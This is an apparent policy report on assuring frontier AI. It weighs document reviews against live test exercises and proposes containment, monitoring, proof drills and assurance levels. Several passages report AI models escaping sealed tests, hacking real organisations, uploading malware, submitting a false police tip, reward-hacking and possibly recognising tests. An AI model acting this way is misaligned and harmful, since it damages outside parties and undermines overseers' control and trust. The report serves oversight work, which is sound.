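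Public funding makes the most sense for building tasks and timing experts, because every overseer can use the results and no single developer has much reason to pay for them. A government could pay for a private set of attack chains and charge each developer only for its own runs. In the budget above, that would cut a developer's bill for the first exercise from $462,000 to $192,000. The government would also decide when to replace the tasks, so a developer that benefits from easy or faulty ones could not keep them in use.

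## Disruption and harm caused by realistic testing

An exercise can also harm people who never agreed to take part. To see how a model behaves in use, an evaluator would ideally give it real tools, an internet connection and few restrictions, but a model with that access can break into systems unrelated to the test. Sealing off the test protects those systems but makes the result weaker evidence about real use. In 2026, tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all affected outside organisations.

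### Tests that reached real organisations

The break-in at Hugging Face, one of the two incidents the EU's AI Office asked about, happened during an internal cyber evaluation at OpenAI. The company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full abilities, but nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

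OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed.

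That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found no other cases as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so a developer has little basis for believing that its past tests harmed nobody until someone has searched the records.

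AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, as was then its standard practice for cyber tests. It asked Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber filters off, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one such incident. AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

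Tasks that looked harmless also caused problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

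In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. Evaluators who took precautions only with hacking tests would have missed this risk.

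Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In Philadelphia, the damage was small because a spam filter worked. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time on a false lead, and a victim's family might have heard about that lead.

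### Pauses and tighter rules

The incidents also interrupted testing. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. During the pause, overseers could get no new independent evidence about how well those models could hack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both kinds had resumed by the end of August. The company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review.

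Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and to confirm that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision, before testing starts. They are also asked to confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way to finish. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

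Anthropic also wants prompts to instruct the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. The prompts in the incidents reported in July falsely stated that Claude had no access. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

These rules still allowed internet access for tests that needed it, if the evaluators could reliably detect and stop a model that left its scope. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

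OpenAI announced in August that it had paused training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) describes a new procedure under which monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. In September, however, an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

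OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure does not include the time taken to notice a breach. Thirty-five seconds would have been less than half a per cent of the two and a half hours that the September agent spent online, so noticing a breach sooner matters much more than halting output faster.

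### What sealed tests miss

Removing internet access does relatively little damage to some tests of hacking ability. On AISI's simulated company network, a model still has to find weaknesses and link 32 steps together. The loss is greater when the internet is part of the task. For example, an agent that books business travel can show that it understands the forms on saved copies of airline websites. But it will not encounter a seat that sells out halfway through the booking or a page whose layout changed that morning, which may be where it makes expensive mistakes.

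Sealed tests also leave out problems that nobody has thought to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. It could then test later models on the same situations without the same risk, but it had to use the model for real work to discover the failures first.

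It is harder still to test what a model does when it realises it has reached a real system. To test this, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. This method can test many variations safely, but its realism came from a transcript of an actual incident. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The murder tip shows that a model can still do unwanted things on real websites without such an instruction, although Anthropic considers those cases much less severe.

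Fully simulated tests can still reveal serious misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another AI model generated the result of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated companies. Several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

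Those milder results should not reassure an overseer too much, because simulations may draw out less of the behaviour than live tests do. Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds in about a fifth of AISI's live runs. The comparison is loose, because the simulations reproduced only some features of the incidents and the models Anthropic compared may not have included Mythos 5.

The new precautions can also change a test's score. If a monitor had ended AISI's nine out-of-scope runs and the evaluators had counted them as failures, the measured success rate could have dropped by up to 21 percentage points. Excluding those runs could also mislead, because the most persistent attempts might be the most likely both to succeed and to go out of scope. Evaluators could report stopped runs separately and give the success rate calculated both ways.

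### Delay, secrecy and diverted work

Waiting for an exercise to finish delays a model's release, which gives the developer a reason to keep the test short. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, which was about long enough to run and check one set of tasks but left little time to follow up on an unexpected result. A shorter window also weakens a negative result, because it allows fewer attempts. After 50 independent failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on a model's success rate is about 6 per cent, but after 15 it is about 18 per cent.

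A longer delay before release affects customers as well as the developer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts longer waits for new autonomous agents and reports that OpenAI's monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent more computing during development. In cybersecurity, defenders wait longer for a tool that could help them find flaws. Attackers wait longer too, so the harm from a delay depends on whether defenders or attackers would have gained more from an earlier release.

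Realistic tests also give outsiders access to things a developer wants to protect. An evaluator might learn how far a model has advanced months before the public does, which competitors would want to know. Evaluators who test hacking ability often work with a version of the model that has its filters turned off, which would be especially valuable to a thief. Using more secure rooms and authorising fewer people reduces this risk but makes it harder for a second evaluator to repeat the test.

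A detailed record of a successful attack helps reviewers check the result, but it also helps anyone who wants to copy the attack. Anthropic published a full transcript from one of the incidents in its September assessment so that other researchers could analyse it, but gave few details of its October cases. Either decision can be reasonable, depending on whether the owners of the affected systems have repaired them and whether the same method would work elsewhere. When publication is too risky, a regulator could read the full record and publish only a conclusion.

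Pauses and investigations can also take time away from safety research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many of OpenAI's workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to upgraded environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, which implies that the pause had stopped some of that work too. Anthropic's alignment researchers had to reconstruct what its models had done and why. They identified recklessness and motivated reasoning as likely causes, but they could not spend those hours testing the next model. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but that transfer began in April, before the company knew about any of these incidents, so the incidents did not cause it.

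### Attacking banks' live systems

Banks also need realistic tests that do not disrupt their customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, although a firm's regulator can change the interval. Specialists study who is likely to attack the firm and then imitate those attackers' methods. They attack the live systems behind critical services, such as payments, because a copy might lack the old software or careless settings that would let a real intruder in.

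A small control team inside the firm manages the exercise. The staff who defend the systems do not know about it, so the test measures how they respond when they think an attack is real. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, which gives the testers time to move slowly and avoid detection, as a patient intruder would. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, so they can still test the later stages.

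The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or services. As a last resort, and with the regulator's approval, the attackers and defenders can continue the test by working together openly, which removes the surprise but may still reveal weaknesses. After the attack, the two sides review what happened, and the firm sends the regulator a summary and a plan for repairs. External testers must carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

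### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Security tests at US nuclear plants are less of a surprise. The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to evaluate security at each plant with mock attacks at least once every three years. A trained team tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use weapons that fire laser signals instead of bullets.

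The commission tells the plant about the exercise several weeks in advance. The plant needs the time to arrange two sets of guards, one to take part in the exercise and one to keep protecting the site with real weapons in case of an actual attack. The notice also makes it less likely that an armed guard will mistake a member of the mock attack force for a real intruder.

The drawback is that the guards have time to prepare. A good result shows that they can defend the plant when they know an attack is coming, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so without warning. DORA's testers can keep their attack secret partly because a mistaken response by a bank's security staff is unlikely to kill anyone.

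### What AI evaluators can borrow

AI evaluators could adopt the control team almost unchanged. Someone would need the authority to stop the test without first asking the people responsible for the release date or the score. A close equivalent to the nuclear plants' second set of guards is a monitor outside the test environment that keeps working if the environment turns out to be connected to the internet. With such a monitor, Anthropic's July incidents might have ended much sooner.

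Leg-ups would also let evaluators keep some of the information they lose by removing live access. AISI already starts some tests by giving the model access to the target network. An evaluator could similarly supply saved pages about newly disclosed flaws when a model asks to look them up. The result would show whether the model could use the pages, though not whether it could have found them by itself.

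Consent is much harder to reproduce. A bank or nuclear plant knows it must undergo these tests and prepares its own safeguards, which the Philadelphia police had no chance to do. An AI evaluator could find a company willing to let a model attack its live systems, but the agreement would not cover the company's suppliers or a stranger whose website has a similar name. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Insurance could help pay for damage to outsiders, but it would not undo a leak of their private data.

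DORA also relies on the attackers being trustworthy. The firm can check their references, and they can lose their jobs or face prosecution if they ignore the agreed limits. In an AI exercise, the attacker is the model being tested, and the evaluator may be running the exercise because nobody knows whether the model will respect limits. The model can also act much faster than a human team and in many copies at once. It might reach another organisation before a control team has met to discuss an alert, so at least some stops need to be automatic.

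The three-year interval would not suit AI models either. Developers released four frontier models during the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so even one 12-week test could finish after newer models had appeared. Evaluators could prepare the environment, the monitoring and the consenting targets in advance and reuse them for each model. They would still have to retest the containment each time, because it might hold against one model but fail against a more capable one.

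OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Evaluators could apply the same condition to high-risk exercises by first writing a plan that states who could be harmed, who can stop the test and how quickly the evaluator will tell anyone affected. A reviewer could check the plan before the test and compare it with the logs afterward.

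## Choosing between documents and exercises, and combining them

An exercise usually costs more than a document review and can harm outsiders, so an overseer needs a reason to run one. Regulators have long faced a related choice about what kind of rule to write. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right kind depends on how much the regulated firms differ and how cheaply the government can measure the results it cares about.

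### Varied firms and hard-to-measure results

If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, a regulator can find one good method and require every firm to use it, which is called technology-based regulation. If the regulator can measure results cheaply, performance-based regulation works well. Management-based regulation is most useful when neither condition holds.

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
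|---|---|---|
| Similar firms, stable technology | Technology-based or performance-based rules | Technology-based rules |
| Varied firms, changing technology | Performance-based rules | Management-based rules |

A good exercise makes results easier to measure, so it can make a performance-based rule practical where it was not before.

Coglianese and Lazer accept a substitute measure if it tracks the result closely. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the process instead of measuring them with a detector. A capability score is also a substitute, because the overseer cares about real attacks. But the score tracks attacks much less closely than a plant's inputs track its emissions, since the number of successful attacks also depends on who wants to attack and how good the defences are.

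Planning requirements work best when firms profit from what they find. Massachusetts, for example, does not require plants to carry out their pollution plans, but in one survey about 80 per cent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

When safety costs the firm money, the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the action, and enforcing the action can discourage the planning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that studying a problem will save it $1 million, and a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal something the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix. The firm can expect to lose $100,000 on top of the cost of the study, so it would rather not do the study. A developer deciding how hard to search its own model for dangerous abilities is in a similar position. An outside exercise weakens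 the incentive to avoid looking, because the developer no longer decides how thorough the search is.

The American meat rules combine safety plans with tests, and set limits for E. coli and Salmonella. Tests alone would not be enough, because inspectors can take only a limited number of samples and meat must sometimes ship before the laboratory results are ready. But a 2002 government report found that inspectors in meat plants typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the safety plans. AI overseers face both problems, since an exercise can include only a few tasks and few regulators have staff who can judge a safety case.

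### The case against uniform tests for general-purpose AI

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares general-purpose models to Swiss army knives. Coglianese and Crum think performance standards can work when a company uses such a model for one narrow task, such as checking legal citations, just as a standard test can work for AI-assisted brakes. But a model's use can change after the test. A restaurant might first use a model to take orders, then let it answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. A good score at taking orders would be no evidence that those answers were safe.

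To write a complete set of performance standards, a regulator would have to identify every problem in advance and find a way to monitor each one. Coglianese and Crum think firms are better placed than regulators to do this if they have the right incentives. They call management-based regulation "arguably the only regulatory strategy" that can handle a technology as varied as AI.

Coglianese and Crum's proposal in *Leashes, not guardrails* combines paperwork with testing. Developers would have to test their own models, for instance by red-teaming, and regulators could order emergency audits after learning of a dangerous defect. The proposal also allows for specific rules on well-understood risks, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when someone asks about self-harm. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the self-driving company's plan might have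 asked for more night-time testing before the fatal crash in Arizona, in which case reading a document would have led to a better exercise.

Stoica (2026) makes a similar argument in the Fortune article *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that nobody can predict what a model will do with a tool that does not exist when the model is certified. He would keep pre-release tests as a baseline but concentrate on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. He also objects in principle to regulating what a system could do instead of what it does. Stoica co-founded and chairs three technology companies, including Arena, which ranks AI models, so he may have a commercial interest in how governments regulate and evaluate AI.

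Unforeseen uses are at least as much of a problem for documents as for tests, because a developer writing a risk report cannot predict future tools either. Stoica's argument therefore supports monitoring systems in use more than it supports replacing tests with documents.

### Dangers specific enough to test

Testing a wide variety of uses matters less when the overseer is worried about a few specific abilities. A regulator couldn't test everything people do with a general-purpose model, but it could test whether the model can attack a company network by itself or copy itself to another computer. Such tests would leave thousands of ordinary uses unexamined. That would be a serious fault if the regulator were certifying that the model is generally safe, but not if it were warning that the model has one of those abilities.

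Stoica's comparison with people also supports some testing in advance. He says society regulates driving and medicine partly through baseline qualifications, and people usually have to pass tests before doing either. The argument for testing first is stronger when harm is severe and hard to reverse, because liability, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge, applies only after someone has suffered harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for example, a regulator cannot take back the copies.

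The strongest reason for exercises is that documents leave out problems the developer hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on chats with the company's contractors for eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026. Until Anthropic noticed the gap, its documents could describe only the safeguards it believed it had.

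A tester could probably have found the gap by sending a few dangerous requests from a contractor's account, but one using an ordinary customer's account might have seen the filters working and reported no problem. To choose the right account, the tester would have needed to know that contractors' chats ran separately, and a developer's internal documents are the obvious place to learn that.

Outside readers can catch faults in reasoning, as METR did when Anthropic overlooked partial automation. They have a much harder time spotting a missing safeguard when the developer sincerely reports that it is working.

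### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose 5 per cent of the systems an overseer assesses are dangerous. A document review catches 40 per cent of the dangerous ones and an exercise catches 80 per cent. The exercise costs $1 million more and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe systems, compared with 5 per cent for the review. Each wrongly blocked system costs society $10 million in lost benefits.

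For every 1,000 systems, exercises catch 40 of the 50 dangerous ones, while reviews catch 20. Exercises cost $1 billion more and block an average of 47.5 more safe systems, which costs another $475 million. The total of $1.475 billion is about $74 million for each of the 20 additional catches, so exercises are worthwhile if missing a dangerous system costs more than that.

If models recognise the test and behave differently, the exercise might catch only 45 per cent of dangerous systems. It would then catch 2.5 more systems than the review, at the same extra cost, and each missed system would have to cost about $590 million to justify the exercise.

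| | Document review | Exercise | Exercise that models recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems caught | 40% | 80% | 45% |
| Safe systems blocked | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a system that passes is dangerous | 3.2% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Cost of a miss above which the exercise pays | – | $74 million | $590 million |

A pass from the weakened exercise is therefore worth hardly more than a pass from the review. If the overseer thinks models are as likely as not to recognise the test, the exercise catches 62.5 per cent on average and is worth its cost above about $131 million. Making the test harder to recognise could be worth a lot of money.

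The price of the exercise only partly determines the threshold. The cyber exercise budgeted earlier cost only $318,000 more than the review. Using that figure instead of $1 million lowers the threshold from $74 million to about $40 million. Most of the remaining cost comes from blocking safe systems.

With either method, about 70 per cent of the blocked systems are safe, because safe systems are much more common than dangerous ones. An overseer should therefore usually investigate an alarming result further before imposing a lasting ban, though it might restrict the system in the meantime if the possible harm is severe.

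Catch rates are the hardest numbers to obtain. Researchers can estimate them by planting a hidden flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe one such game in which a team with the model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. One game cannot establish a catch rate, but repeated games could at least show which methods fail most often. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

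### Using documents to choose the tests

An overseer can use different methods on different systems. Suppose a quick reading of the files divides the 1,000 systems into 200 with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and 800 with a 1.25 per cent chance. If the other numbers stay the same, exercises are worth their cost in the riskier group when a miss costs more than $17.5 million, and in the safer group when it costs more than about $300 million. An overseer who puts the cost of a miss at $100 million would test the 200 and only review the documents of the rest.

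Documents can also help the overseer decide what to test within a single system. For Fable 5.1, a tester could start with the interfaces where Opus 4.8 does not take over blocked requests. Meeting minutes might record an engineer's worry about one kind of attack, and an incident log might show which safeguards have failed before.

If the overseer uses only the files to decide what to test, however, the exercise can also miss what the developer overlooked, and a developer can write its file to look low-risk. The overseer could keep perhaps a fifth of its testing budget for systems and tasks it picks at random or that outside experts suggest. Any surprising result from these tests would be a reason to trust the files less.

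Using both methods catches more dangerous systems than using either alone. If their errors are independent and either one can block a release, the two together catch 88 per cent of dangerous systems, compared with 80 per cent for the exercise alone. If models recognise the test, the exercise alone catches only 45 per cent, and adding the document review raises this to 67 per cent, so the review adds most when the exercise is weak. However, the combination also blocks 14.5 per cent of safe systems. It would catch fewer dangerous systems if both methods tended to miss the same ones, for example because the testers relied on the developer's description of the threat.

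### Rerunning the developer's tests

A developer has often run more tests than an outsider could repeat, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors rerun a sample. If ten of the 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic gave METR for Mythos 5.1 had been wrong, rerunning 20 benchmarks chosen at random would have had a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. With only one wrong score, the chance would have been about 9 per cent.

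Choosing the tests at random matters because a developer that knew which ones the auditor would repeat could take particular care over them. The auditor might still add some tests deliberately, such as any whose result fell just below a threshold.

A different result on a rerun does not prove that the developer misreported the test. A model that completes an attack in 30 per cent of attempts will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore compare the logs, settings and number of attempts before alleging misreporting. A matching result confirms what the developer did, but not that the test was well designed. If the original token limit was too low, the rerun will reproduce the same misleading failure, so auditors also need their own tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions and pass marks before seeing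 the results, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria afterwards.

### Events that trigger new tests

A system can become more dangerous without a new model. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of switching on a new tool, loosening a filter or changing which model handles which requests. They would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, hold reviews after events such as new releases and serious incidents, and use automatic monitoring for behaviour that can change daily.

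There is still no agreement on how much a system must change before an earlier finding no longer applies. Repeating the full exercise after every adjusted setting would take up most of evaluators' time. A possible compromise is to run a short set of tests after every notable change, and to repeat the full exercise only if the results of those tests differ from earlier ones.

The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face shows why the terms of a review should be set before an incident. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing again. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

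The incident also fell outside California's reporting duty, which Goyal and colleagues say covers only narrowly defined events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A better rule would cover escapes during testing, even those that cause little harm. It would also specify in advance which models investigators may query and for how long.

### Proof drills

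An overseer can test a company's records as well as its models. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a March 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes that companies regularly practise reconstructing one recent decision in which AI played a part. An examiner could request the same reconstruction during an inspection or after a complaint.

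In Bouzoukas's example, a firm uses AI to prioritise customer complaints, and a reviewer asks why one safety complaint received a low priority. The firm's ethics statement and its chart of who is responsible for what may both be accurate, but they don't answer the question, and the firm has no record linking the complaint to the AI's output and the final decision.

The case file in a proof drill has four parts:

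- a timestamped record of the input, the AI's output, any human changes and the action taken
- the version of the system in use at the time, with its instructions, main settings and approvals
- the information that shaped the outcome and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks they made and any changes that followed

Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for some kinds of work and adjusting it to the risk. A company that fails the drill should repair the gap and repeat the drill, though failing does not necessarily mean it did anything wrong. The drill takes few resources because it involves one case, and it would expose symbolic compliance that a review of policies could miss.

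A drill might have found the gap in Anthropic's filters, because a file on a single contractor chat would have had to state which filters were running at the time. But if contractor chats made up 1 per cent of all conversations, eleven monthly drills, each on one randomly chosen conversation, would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Drills on one case from each route into the system would have included a contractor chat in the first round.

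Drills also have limits. A company can perfectly reconstruct a bad decision, and complete records of past conversations may contain no sign of an ability that nobody has yet tried to use.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues arrange these methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which includes both documents and tests. The dates for when each level will be ready are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assumed significant investment soon afterwards.

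| Level | Access | Methods | Can detect | Can miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Auditor's own capability tests, some red-teaming, a few interviews | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | Already |
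| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | Rerunning developer tests, extensive red-teaming, checks for sandbagging and for swapped models | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full internals of all models; training data; any process or decision | Years of continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, tracking of computing use | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that cancel earlier findings | Collusion between several parties; sabotaged monitoring; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
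| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; physical sites at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 auditors might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would be useful to a buyer, but it would be weak grounds for clearing a frontier model, because a better-equipped attacker might succeed. AAL-2 auditors could add that the developer's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4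 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side must assume that the other might cheat.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the literature. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was not a full AAL-2 audit, because it covered only one question and METR did not test the unreleased models. Anthropic now gives a METR team employee-like access, which could bring later work closer to AAL-2 if that access includes running tests.

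A credible audit requires more than access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements. The evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Using several teams would also reduce blind spots, provided they did not all use the same tests.

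More access does not always improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, its number of queries and how much of a model's internals it could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internals for measuring bias in simple classifiers. Seeing the internals was decisive for detecting a developer that had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. For spotting lies by four language models, seeing one hidden layer rather than none made the crucial difference, and seeing more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

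These audits were simulated, and better methods might reveal more with the same access. Still, they suggest that an overseer should choose the kind of access based on the question. A hiring-bias audit like New York's may need more data from real applicants, while a check for deception may need some access to the model's internals.

### The EU's documents-first order

The EU's AI Office must ask for information before testing a model for compliance. This helps a small office because reading takes fewer resources than testing, and the answers can help it choose which interfaces, models and safeguards to test. The rule also suits a law that Coglianese and Crum regard as largely management-based, since many of the duties concern how a developer manages risk.

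The weakness is that the law requires this information to prove insufficient before testing is justified, and a file can look complete but be wrong. Before April 2026, Anthropic could have sincerely told a regulator that its biological filters were running, and the regulator would have had little reason to call that insufficient. Testing is therefore easiest to justify when a developer's file is visibly poor, even though the most misleading files may be well written.

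Proof drills could help here. The Office could ask a developer for the complete records of a few conversations, chosen from different routes into the system, and set a short deadline. If the developer could not produce them in time, the Office would have good evidence that its information was insufficient. A drill would still not reveal a dangerous ability that had left no trace in the records.

When the Office investigates systemic risk, the law does not require it to read documents before testing, and it should not adopt that order by habit. The harm from a miss is most likely to exceed the thresholds in the example above for models that pose systemic risk, and reading first also takes time. Fifteen weeks after sending its first formal requests, the Office had still not announced an evaluation. It could instead prepare a small set of cyber and biological tests in advance, start them while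 waiting for a developer's answers, and then use those answers to plan a longer evaluation.

It is unclear whether the power to investigate systemic risk would support a routine test of every new model, because the Commission has not publicly tried it. The Office could begin with cases that give it a specific reason to investigate, such as an escape from a test environment or a warning from the scientific panel. It could then ask the developer for records of past escapes and have its own experts test whether the current model can still escape.
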